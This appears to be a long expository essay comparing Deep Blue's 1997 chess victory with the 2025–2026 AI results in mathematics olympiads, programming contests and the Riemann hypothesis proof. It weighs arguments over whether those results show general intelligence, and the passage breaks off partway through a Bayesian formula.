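# The chess precedent in debates over whether recent AI milestones signal AGI

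## Computer chess and the expectation it disproved

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. The hypothesis had stood for 167 years, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus likened the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over the world champion, Garry Kasparov. People often bring up Deep Blue after results like this one. It beat the best human player at a game that many people had thought no machine could master without general intelligence, yet it could do nothing else. The chess precedent is the use of that fact as an argument about later milestones.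 Some people cite it to deny that a new result is evidence of general intelligence. Others reply that today's systems are a different kind of machine, or that the real lesson of 1997 is that critics raise the standard each time a machine meets it.

### Why chess seemed to need general intelligence

The expectation is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) set out the basic design that later chess programs followed. Shannon chose to start with chess because its rules and goal are sharply defined, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, its separate squares and moves suit a digital machine, and people generally held that playing it well takes thinking. Shannon wrote that a program that played well would therefore force people either to admit that a machine can think or to narrow their concept of thinking.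 Shannon also hoped that chess would act as a "wedge" for more important problems, including translating between languages, logical deduction and orchestrating a melody.

Chess attracted AI researchers partly because calculation alone did not look sufficient to play it well. A game has far too many continuations for any computer to follow them all to the end, so a player has to judge positions whose outcome nobody knows. Strong human players do this with what feels to them like understanding. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, said in a 1958 paper on chess programs that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

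Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made a more specific prediction in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a Pulitzer-winning book about minds, machines and self-reference. He speculated that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. Any programs that could would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and one of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He argued that real intelligence depends on an ability to "jump out of the system", to look at what one is doing from outside, and that nobody could confine a program with that ability to chess.

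The 1958 paper tied a chess machine to insight into human thought, and it is hard to say exactly what would have refuted that. Hofstadter, by contrast, claimed that no machine would reach championship skill without broader abilities, so a single narrow champion would be enough to disprove him. Not everyone shared his expectation. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis recalled finding the prediction far-fetched even in 1979, though he allowed that hindsight might have coloured the memory.

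Both claims rested on the assumption that a machine would reach the top by playing roughly as people play. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, writes in *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999) that early programs were designed to emulate human chess thinking. In the late 1970s, the program Chess 4.5 showed that engineering for speed might get further. Simon admitted to a New York Times reporter in February 1996 that he had not understood that brute force, rather than selectivity, would bring machines level with people (*Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, The Spokesman-Review).

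### How Deep Blue worked

Deep Blue chose its moves by tree search. It explored possible moves, the replies to them and the moves after those as branches, and compared the positions at the ends of the branches. The branches usually stop before the game ends, so an evaluation function assigns a number to each unfinished position. In Shannon's sample version, each side gets 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, loses half a point for each badly placed pawn, and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move it has. The position's value is the difference between the two sides' totals. The program then works backwards from the ends of the branches, assuming that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the move with the best resulting value.

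IBM built hardware to do this very fast. The 1997 machine had 30 general-purpose processors controlling 480 custom chess chips, each of which could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together the chips sustained about 200 million. In a typical search, the processors searched the first eight half-moves (single moves by one player) and passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched four more. Where checks, captures and the like left a player little choice, the software followed the line further, to about 40 half-moves.

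Hsu is clear that speed was secondary in the 1997 design. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996. They were level after four games, but Kasparov then identified the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu's team attributed the loss to gaps in the machine's chess knowledge and to Kasparov's ability to learn. They redesigned the chips to hold as much chess knowledge as possible, encoded as features of a position whose weights the engineers could adjust separately. Some of this knowledge is not in any chess book because human players never need it. Hsu wrote that a chess computer optimises exactly what its programmers specify, which can produce play so strange that someone has to add a correction.

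Deep Blue relied on an opening book for the first few moves of a game. *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, by the computer scientist Richard Korf (1997), describes this book as a rote table of moves. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), three of the machine's builders, also credit a database of grandmaster games.

The six-game rematch took place in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second in a way that shocked even the machine's developers, and resigned the sixth on 11 May, giving Deep Blue the match by 3½–2½. The world title was not at stake, but it was the first match Kasparov had ever lost, as the psychologist Christopher Chabris noted in *Brave New Chess World*.

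### What Deep Blue could not do

In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997) observed that the machine could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up, or discuss the game it had just won. Davis, writing about the 1996 version, listed questions that any beginner can answer and Deep Blue could not, such as what checkmate is and whether a bishop on a black square will ever be on a white one. According to Davis, it could not learn or abstract, and could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality".

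Davis nevertheless thought that the 1996 match had proved Hofstadter right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won it by stepping outside the game, working out what kind of opponent he faced and steering play towards its weak points. That is a fair reading of 1996. In the 1997 match, Deep Blue's team made this kind of adjustment for it, changing the weights of the positional features between games, according to Hsu. The engineers therefore arguably supplied the overview that Hofstadter thought a champion would need. But this does little to support his prediction, because during a game the machine had only its search and its evaluation function, and those were enough to beat Kasparov.

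Observers disagreed about whether Deep Blue was thinking. Simon thought it was, because it discarded useless possibilities as well as calculating at great speed, and people do both in different proportions. The philosopher John Searle called it a "hunk of junk" and compared it with a pocket calculator. IBM said on its web pages that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Korf thought this was plainly wrong, since the search methods at Deep Blue's core came out of AI research in the 1950s.

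McDermott's position separates two complaints about Deep Blue that people tend to confuse. He rejected the complaint that it searched blindly and so understood nothing, because a single neuron is just as blind, and any real explanation of intelligence will have to build it out of parts that are not intelligent. He accepted the complaint that Deep Blue was narrow, because breadth seems to be the essence of intelligence. He settled on calling the machine a "little bit" intelligent. The chess precedent depends only on the complaint about narrowness, since Simon and Searle could have argued about thought for years without disputing that Deep Blue played chess and did nothing else.

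Hofstadter changed his mind about chess early. In February 1996, when Deep Blue had taken one game from Kasparov in a match it went on to lose, he told the New York Times, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that one could bypass deep thinking in chess the way one can fly without flapping wings. In a 2007 interview he said he would not have predicted that such a boring kind of program would defeat the champion. He kept his beliefs about minds, and in 1996 he shifted the test from chess to music and literature, which he thought require a soul. He also did not accept that the machine had taught anyone how people play. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he says in a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*.

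### The precedent as an argument

Set out in steps, the argument from chess is short.

1. People thought that task X required general intelligence.
2. A machine did X.
3. That machine had no general intelligence.

So X did not require general intelligence.

The conclusion follows from the machine's success and its narrowness, whatever people had expected beforehand. But those expectations are the reason people still care about the case. Nobody draws lessons from a calculator that can multiply but can't discuss poetry. Chess is instructive because informed people, some of whom had spent their careers on the subject, had singled it out as a task that would demand much more than it did.

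The argument shows that a machine doesn't necessarily have general intelligence just because it does something that seems to require it. Hofstadter's prediction implied that a machine that played championship chess would have general intelligence, but Deep Blue played at that level without it.

Deep Blue's victory disproved the claim that any chess champion must have general intelligence, but one counterexample cannot show that no task requires it. Chess may have been a bad guess about which tasks do. It has features that many tasks lack. Searle pointed out that both players see everything relevant and that every position has an optimal move, which is not true of football or war. Shannon had recommended chess for much the same reason, that its moves and its goal are sharply defined. A task with vague goals, missing information and no fixed list of permitted moves might still require broad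 intelligence, and Deep Blue's victory is no evidence either way.

The argument also does not settle whether a new machine that does X has general intelligence. A task that can be done without general intelligence can also be done by someone who has it, as Kasparov did with chess. Anyone who cites Deep Blue to argue that a later system is narrow therefore has to establish that system's narrowness separately. This was easy for Deep Blue in 1997 because it could only play chess, but whether later systems are narrow is often the point in dispute.

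A weaker argument from the chess precedent avoids this burden. People misjudged what chess demands, so they should put less trust in their sense of what other tasks demand, including the tasks that now impress them. This seems right, and it applies to any machine. The argument can lower confidence that a milestone shows generality, but it cannot show that the system lacks generality. How much it should lower confidence depends on how closely the new task resembles chess.

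### Terms needed for later systems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most or all of the cognitive work humans can do. Definitions differ mainly on whether the system must do most or all of that work, and whether it must match ordinary people or experts. Deep Blue is the standard example of a narrow system, which is built for one kind of task and cannot do others.

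Claude and its main competitors are language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted in training. Developers first train it to predict text, then to follow instructions and solve problems. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. Developers often teach this by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that are rewarded.

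Reward is easiest to assign in a verifiable domain, where a program can check automatically whether an answer is right. Arithmetic qualifies, as do finished chess games, since the rules settle who won, but no program can determine for certain whether somebody negotiated a contract well. Much of mathematics has become verifiable through Lean, a programming language and proof checker that can verify a proof step by step. Somebody first has to write the proof in Lean, and AI systems now help with that too. Anthropic describes Claude and a staff member doing this for one of Claude's earlier results on the Riemann zeta function. Lean proofs can draw on mathlib, a shared library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics.

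In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, published in October 2026, Marcus (2026) responded to a large release of mathematical results by an unreleased OpenAI model. He wrote that the system could be a legitimate step toward AGI, or it could be a clever use of Lean and synthetic data (machine-generated training examples) in a verifiable domain, with "no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had disclosed so little about its method that outsiders had almost no way to tell which it was.

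## The case that contest wins by general-purpose models go beyond Deep Blue

Between July and September 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal results at the leading contests in school mathematics and university programming. OpenAI's researchers said they had not built their systems for those contests. If they are right, the comparison with Deep Blue fails, because it depends most on the winning system being narrow.

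### The mathematics olympiad of 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for people under 20 who have not yet gone to university. Contestants take two exams of four and a half hours, with three problems in each, and write a full proof for every problem they solve. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. About 8% of contestants win gold, according to Google's announcement of its result, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025).

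The first problem of 2025 is an example. It involves a triangular array of dots with n dots along each side (n is at least 3), and n straight lines that together pass through every dot. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. The contestant has to find how many of the lines can be sunny. The answer is 0, 1 or 3, however large the triangle. Trying small triangles may suggest this, but the contestant has to prove it for all of them.

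OpenAI gave the 2025 IMO problems to an unreleased experimental reasoning model. The model kept to the contestants' time limits, had no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems, for 35 points. The programmer Simon Willison collected the researchers' statements in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025). OpenAI arranged the marking itself. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. In an interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the model's developers recalled that it used a great deal of computing power on the sixth problem and then returned "no answer".

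An advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think also scored 35, working in ordinary language within the same time limit, and IMO coordinators marked its proofs by the criteria they use for students. A year earlier, Google's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had needed experts to translate the problems into formal languages, and up to three days of computation, to reach silver. Thang Luong, who led the Google effort, pointed out that a team without official marking might have lost a point and dropped to silver, according to *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad*. That is a reasonable doubt about OpenAI's medal, but a score of 34 would make little difference to the argument about generality.

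Neither company's customers could have got these results at the time. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly set competitions, found that the best models it tried scored slightly under 40% on the same olympiad. The companies' models worked within the contestants' time limit but with different resources. OpenAI's team ran a good deal of computation in parallel and would not explain in detail how.

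### The programming finals of 2025

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours and write programs that solve algorithmic problems, with penalties for slow or incorrect submissions, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Computer Science Team Achieves Best-Ever Finish at Programming Contest World Finals*. A program that fails on a few cases earns no credit. At the 2025 World Finals in Baku, 139 teams faced 12 problems. The winners, St Petersburg State University, solved 11, and the University of Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong University solved 10 each, according to the results site CPHOF.

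OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems in the university coding competition. They competed in an onsite track for AI systems, with the same five hours and the same judging as the human teams, according to a company statement in VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI*. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released to the public the month before, and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 answered 11 problems correctly, and the experimental model solved the last and hardest one on the ninth submission. Willison (2025) later learned from an OpenAI researcher that both models could compile and test their programs but had no internet access.

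Gemini 2.5 Deep Think competed remotely, started ten minutes after the human teams, and solved 10 of the 12 problems. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports a combined time of 677 minutes, which would have placed the model second. Tokyo's combined time for ten solutions was 1,116 minutes. Several Gemini agents each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and then revised their work based on all the agents' attempts.

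One of the ten problems Gemini solved was Problem C, which no human team solved. The task is to set a network of ducts so that liquid fills a group of reservoirs as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many settings. Gemini's solution first gives each reservoir a priority value, a number for how much to favour it over the others. For any set of priorities, dynamic programming (a standard technique that builds the answer to a large problem from answers to smaller ones) finds the best setting of the ducts. Gemini then used the minimax theorem, a result from game theory, to turn the original problem into a search for the priorities that constrain the flow most. That search is manageable because the space of priorities is shaped like a bowl, so a program can close in on the lowest point by repeatedly discarding part of the range.

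### The contests in 2026

The next olympiad, held in Shanghai in July 2026, had 666 contestants from 117 teams, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Seven contestants scored full marks. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reported that two AI models from Chinese companies, Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0, also scored full marks. The organisers released the problems to the companies only after the human contestants had finished, and set a time limit. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited human intervention and the IMO's organisers received the solutions for grading.

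There is no ICPC result for 2026 yet. The Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave 15–20 November as the dates of the 2026 World Finals, but ICPC now lists them for 4–9 April 2027.

### The argument from how the winners came about

When OpenAI announced its olympiad result, Noam Brown, one of the three researchers at the core of the effort, contrasted it with earlier AI victories in Go, poker, the video game Dota and the negotiation game Diplomacy. For those games, he wrote, researchers typically spent years on an AI that "masters one narrow domain and does little else". The olympiad model was a reasoning model that incorporated new general-purpose techniques. Brown had previously built AI for poker, and he and his colleague Alexander Wei had both worked on AI for Diplomacy. They told Sequoia Capital that the field was moving so fast that it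 no longer seemed worth spending years on a system that could do only one task.

Wei, who led the effort, likewise said that the model reached its level through advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute (computing power used while answering a question), "not via narrow, task-specific methodology". The final push took about two months, on infrastructure that OpenAI also used for its other products. The team did not use Lean, a formal language for writing proofs, because Wei thought that far more of the world's problems can be solved by informal reasoning than can be written out in a formal language.

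Wei was also excited about the kind of feedback involved. Much of the earlier work in reinforcement learning had depended on answers that a program could check. Every answer in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, is a whole number from 0 to 999, whereas an olympiad proof runs to pages and can take an expert hours to grade. Progress on such proofs suggested that training could work where no simple check exists, as in a great deal of ordinary work. That inference has limits, because a proof is still either right or wrong and experts nearly always come to agree which.

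If the contests had been cancelled, IBM would have been left with a stock of chess chips, while OpenAI would still have had a language model and training methods that it planned to use elsewhere.

Quoc Le, who advised Google's teams for both contests, called the ICPC result equivalent to Deep Blue's victory and "even bigger", because the task was less constrained than a board game. The computer scientist Stuart Russell disputed this claim. Le used Deep Blue as a measure of importance, while Brown used machines of that kind as a contrast, but their remarks are compatible. Deep Blue's engineers supplied its entire representation of the game, including the opening book. Nobody can write an opening book for the ICPC, because the problems are new each time. The statement of Problem C doesn't mention priority values or list the moves that a solver may make, so Gemini had to find a way to represent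 the problem before it could start any search. This is a real difference from chess, although a contest problem still comes with a complete statement and an exact standard of success.

### Three meanings of "general-purpose"

When a developer calls a contest winner general-purpose, it may be making any of three claims:

- The same weights, meaning the numbers that training adjusts, also do other tasks.
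- The same training recipe works in other fields.
- The developer did no training specifically for the contest.

The claim that the same weights can win a contest and do other work is strongest for the ICPC. GPT-5, which the public was already using for many other tasks, solved 11 of the 12 problems. For the olympiad, OpenAI said its model was "the same kind of LLM we train for language, coding, and science", according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. That is a weaker claim than saying it was the same model, and outsiders could not try the olympiad model on anything else. Google said it would give a version of its olympiad model to mathematicians and then to subscribers. By September, subscribers had a lightweight version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

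OpenAI's researchers based their case mainly on the training method, but in July 2025 they were still only planning to use it elsewhere. When the interviewer asked whether a model that excels at competition mathematics will excel at everything else, Wei replied that the team had aimed at general techniques and was excited to apply them in other domains. Wei's colleague Sheryl Hsu called this a hope, and Brown said it would take time. Lin and Cheng went further in Google's ICPC announcement, writing that the contest takes the same skills as designing drugs or microchips, but they offered no results from either field. They also wrote that the ICPC result built directly on the olympiad one, which is some evidence that the methods carry over from mathematics to programming, though the two fields have a lot in common.

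Only OpenAI claimed to have done no contest-specific training. It said it "did not train any model specifically for the ICPC", and Hsu said nothing about the olympiad system was very specific to the IMO. Google said it gave its olympiad model extra reinforcement learning on reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data, a curated collection of good solutions, and general hints on how to approach IMO problems. For the ICPC, it built on that work and trained Gemini on some of the hardest coding problems programmers have faced.

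OpenAI's denial doesn't rule out a lot of relevant practice, because a company can routinely train a model on thousands of old contest problems without training it for any one event. The team also clearly had the olympiad in mind, since Wei described the last couple of months as a sprint to get everything ready for it.

Google's special training does not make Gemini a narrow system like Deep Blue. Human medallists also practise on past problems for years, and nobody concludes that they can do nothing else. The training does make a medal weaker evidence of how Gemini would perform on tasks for which it had no such training, just as a good mark is weaker evidence of a student's wider ability if the student drilled for that exam.

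The claim about weights answers the charge of narrowness most directly, but it is not quite enough either. If IBM had put Deep Blue and a chatbot in one box, the box could have done other tasks, but its chess would still have shown nothing about general ability. Brown and Wei's argument works only if the contest skill comes from the same abilities the model uses for other tasks. Their descriptions of their methods make that plausible, but a contest score cannot establish it.

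*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports an August 2026 result from language models specialised for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. On the 2025 problems, the smaller model scored 130 points before this training and 291 after it. With a procedure that repeatedly generates, evaluates and refines different solutions, it reached 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. The developers then built a version of their larger model specifically for the 2026 contest. Under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, it scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human scored 498.27.

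These models differ from Deep Blue because they started out as general language models. Still, more than two-thirds of the smaller model's final score came from specialisation and the refining procedure. Openly specialised systems can thus win the same kind of contest as systems that their developers call general, and an observer cannot tell the two apart from the scores alone.

### What outsiders could check

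In 2025, outsiders had to rely on the developers' accounts of how they had trained their models. The IMO and the ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were correct, but according to Google's announcements, neither body validated the system or the process behind them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the olympiad results should change people's expectations, conceded in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that details were lacking and that "no one knows how much of this will generalize".

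Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, an early outside test commissioned by Google, examined the public version of the olympiad model. Epoch found that the model could be a helpful research assistant and had become better at precise computation and at using background knowledge, but that it showed limited creativity and had some trouble with citations. Winning a gold medal evidently did not guarantee that a model would be equally skilled across mathematics, let alone in other fields.

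Part of the objection no longer holds for later models. In July 2026 Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave that year's IMO problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the startup Axiom Math. All four scored 42 out of 42, AFP reported. A year earlier the best models in *MathArena*'s test had not reached 40%. Axiom Math specialises in mathematics, but the other three companies sell general assistants. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised the solutions.

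In July 2026, an OpenAI system also beat every human in the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest in Japan for the world's best competitive programmers. It solved all five problems, including two that no human solved, and scored 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. OpenAI sponsored the event. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which went on general release that week, with a small program for using more computing power at test time.

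This is good evidence for the claim about weights. By mid-2026, skill at this level was no longer confined to developers' internal experimental models, and the companies were selling models of this kind for very different work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, reports that a single model improved at programming, operating a computer and long pieces of knowledge work, as well as mathematical and scientific reasoning. The public releases do not show how much contest practice went into the training, so outsiders still depend on what the developers choose to disclose.

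## The case that today's results repeat Deep Blue

People compare new AI results to Deep Blue for different reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called this a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", meaning that mathematicians needed to discuss seriously where to go next. Others make the comparison to deny that such results are a step towards general intelligence. They give several reasons, and a good reply to one may not answer the others.

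### Mathematics as a formal domain

The astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, calls OpenAI's October results an achievement, "full stop". But he argues that mathematics exists entirely within the rules of logic, much as chess exists within the rules about how pieces move, so machines good at applying formal rules step by step were always going to master both. The other sciences depend on experiments, and even Einstein relied on people who had spent years getting reliable data out of metal and glass. Nobody can derive mountains, living things or societies from axioms. Scientists have to encounter them in the world before they can see what there is to explain, and Frank thinks current AI is very bad at this kind of contextual understanding.

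Formal rules do guarantee that if a statement has a proof, a machine that lists every possible sequence of steps and checks each one will eventually find it. For any interesting theorem, this would take far longer than the age of the universe, and if no proof exists, the machine may run forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every statement, whether a proof exists. The rules determine which steps a proof may contain, but are little help in choosing among them.

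So formality may explain why machines would master mathematics at some point, but it doesn't explain why they did so much of it in 2026. People who knew perfectly well that mathematics is formal expected to wait much longer. Days before the Riemann proof, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that someone would resolve the hypothesis in 2035, and a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

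Language models were also unlikely to succeed by following rules. Häggström quotes a 2019 essay in which the writer Scott Alexander observed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, couldn't count past five without mistakes. A pocket calculator was much better at formal rules. Frank could reply that formality helped in another way, by letting developers check answers automatically and train models on the results. That seems a better argument than the one he gives, and it is close to Marcus's.

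Frank's point about experiments is true, but it applies to people too. No human theorist can deduce that a mountain exists or know how a new experiment will turn out. The need for experiments limits how fast any intelligence could advance biology, so it can't show that a particular system is narrow. To show that, Frank would need evidence that models do much worse than scientists when both have the same observations, for instance at noticing what needs explaining or deciding what to measure next. If models did such tasks well across several experimental sciences, that would refute him.

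Frank also quotes an open letter in which leading mathematicians describe problem-solving as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. If they are right, AI has so far succeeded in the part of mathematics that most resembles chess, which supports Frank's scepticism about those successes. But mathematics as a whole would then be less like chess than he suggests.

### Lean, mathlib and other special resources

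Alpöge and Claude's proof reminded Marcus of Deep Blue's victory, "an absolutely amazing use of brute force in a special-purpose way" that didn't generalise to much else. He makes the comparison because they relied heavily on Lean and on mathlib, which hundreds if not thousands of people had built over several years. Medicine has nothing like mathlib, and Marcus presumes that mathlib is of little value for open-ended problems in biology, business or robotics.

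An early program by Douglas Lenat helps to explain why a checker matters so much. In a July 2026 interview, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalled that the program looked for new mathematical ideas by combining existing ones. It produced hundreds, most of them junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. Nobody has to do this with a famous conjecture and Lean, because the conjecture defines success in advance and Lean rejects every attempt that fails. A company can also use Lean's results as a reward in training, whereas doctors have no program that can check a treatment plan this way.

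Marcus is on firm ground about the Riemann proof. Alpöge did not publish a conventional paper in English, as Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, explains. He released 17 million lines of Lean. It is hard to see how anyone could have trusted an argument of that length without an automatic checker. (Mathlib itself is only about an eighth as long, so Alpöge and Claude could not have taken most of the proof from it.)

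Other results seem to have depended less on Lean. OpenAI's olympiad team did not use it in 2025. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), a review of OpenAI's October release written within four days of it, reports that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. That figure would probably be much higher if Lean had guided the search for every proof, though OpenAI could still have used Lean in training. "Brute force" is also a doubtful description of these results. Only 78 of the 372 were counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by trying enough cases, and the rest were mostly general proofs. The review very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

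Even where a system did depend on Lean, Marcus's conclusion doesn't follow from that alone. Scientists aren't narrow just because they use instruments that are useless in other fields. Deep Blue's chess chips were part of the player, whereas Lean is a tool, and Claude can write software or summarise a contract without it. For the comparison with Deep Blue to hold, Marcus has to show that the abilities Claude acquired in training are themselves confined to problems with checkable answers.

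After an OpenAI model did very well on a set of abstraction puzzles, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that he suspected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and expected the best performance in verifiable domains. Strong performance on open-ended tasks would count against him. But a model that did best in verifiable domains would not necessarily support his case, because a general system could also be strongest where answers can be checked. It would have had clearer feedback in training there and could catch more of its own mistakes. Mitchell's interviewer, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, also pointed out that AI companies like to demonstrate their systems on mathematics, where they can verify success. A narrow system and an uneven general one would therefore both have their most visible successes in mathematics. To tell them apart, one has to check whether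 the system is merely less good in its weaker fields or can do almost nothing there.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, accepts much of Marcus's premise but draws an alarming conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Yudkowsky gave no evidence from other fields for this expectation. If he is right, AI limited to verifiable domains is much less restricted than AI limited to chess.

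Marcus also argues that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed to guide Claude for months, as Alpöge did. Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz quotes, gives both of them a large part. He says he had the two of them working to combine two ideas and guided them to the right setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The need for guidance is good evidence that Claude cannot yet do everything a leading mathematician does, but it does little to show that Claude resembles Deep Blue, which was narrow even though it chose its moves without help.

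Six weeks before the Riemann post, Marcus had left open whether OpenAI's October results showed any generality. He concluded that outsiders had "zero idea" how far the results would generalise beyond mathematics, because OpenAI had not disclosed the model's architecture, how it was trained, how often it failed, or whether Lean only checked finished proofs or was used repeatedly as proofs were proposed and corrected.

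Some of this information soon came out. Leech and colleagues put the success rate at 372 of about 4,000 problems, counting partial solutions. But only ten of the proofs came with the prompts OpenAI had used, and the success rate does little to settle whether the training built a general ability or a mathematical one. Marcus's October position seems better supported than the comparison with Deep Blue, since a lack of information is a reason to suspend judgement, not to think the method special-purpose. Marcus also hedged in his November post, writing only that the generality of Alpöge's method is "not at all obvious".

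### What Deep Blue led to

In September 2025, Stuart Russell objected to Quoc Le's claim about Gemini's programming result, saying that Deep Blue had had "essentially no impact" on applied AI after 1997. He granted that code has to work to succeed in the contest, so the result might point to more accurate coding systems.

Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue. He recalls that many people wrote that Deep Blue would change the world, and says it didn't. He quotes Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis "doesn't help you negotiate a contract better", and notes that the news had not moved Anthropic's shares much in after-hours trading.

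This argument works only if a lack of consequences is evidence of a lack of generality. That is easy to show for Deep Blue, because its chips and evaluation function were of no use for anything except chess. With later systems, it is important to separate the consequences of a result from those of the system that produced it. A theorem about prime numbers won't help anyone negotiate a contract, but that is no evidence that Alpöge couldn't negotiate one, and it leaves open whether Claude could. The share price is even less informative, because it reflects what investors expect the company to earn and because Marcus was writing two days after the announcement, while Russell could look back on 28 years.

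Russell's concession about code points to a difference between programming and chess. A good chess move is useful only in a game of chess, but companies pay for programs that work. A system that was good at programming and nothing else could still have large effects on the economy. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is about as narrow as Deep Blue, and biologists worldwide use it. So the size of a system's effects doesn't show whether it is general. A general system might have little effect if it were too expensive or too unreliable for most employers.

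In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) defends the value of the results. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, and he does not expect anyone to deploy one of them, a very slightly faster method for the Fourier transform (a standard calculation in signal processing), any time soon. But he says that anyone who "harps on this" misunderstands how mathematics eventually leads to advances in science and technology. He is confident that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could do new things with them, some practical. This is a good reason to think that the results will matter more than a chess match did, but it is not evidence that the system can do anything besides mathematics.

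Häggström, a mathematical statistician, replies that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research. He says the same of software engineering and cybersecurity, where AI has also advanced quickly. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may therefore soon be able to help build better AI systems. If so, the comparison with chess is badly misleading, because Deep Blue's skill at chess was no help in designing its successor. However, Häggström asserts that these abilities are similar without measuring the similarity, and people can misjudge which skills go together, as they did in 1997.

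He also discusses the suggestion that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than people thought, which applies the usual lesson of chess to mathematics. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, conceded this but replied that much more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier to find than expected.

### Specialised systems that do the same task

The redundancy argument is that olympiad problems don't require general intelligence, because specialised systems can solve them, so a medal is weak evidence of generality whichever system wins it. This doesn't depend on how the winning system works or on what follows from its success. Google's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which reached silver-medal standard in 2024, are the examples of specialised systems here, as Deep Blue is in the original argument about chess.

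Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the point more exact. Write G for "the system is general" and N for "the system is narrow", and assume for simplicity that it must be one or the other. Then:

(odds of G to N after the medal) = (odds before) × (probability of a medal if G) ÷ (probability of a medal if N)

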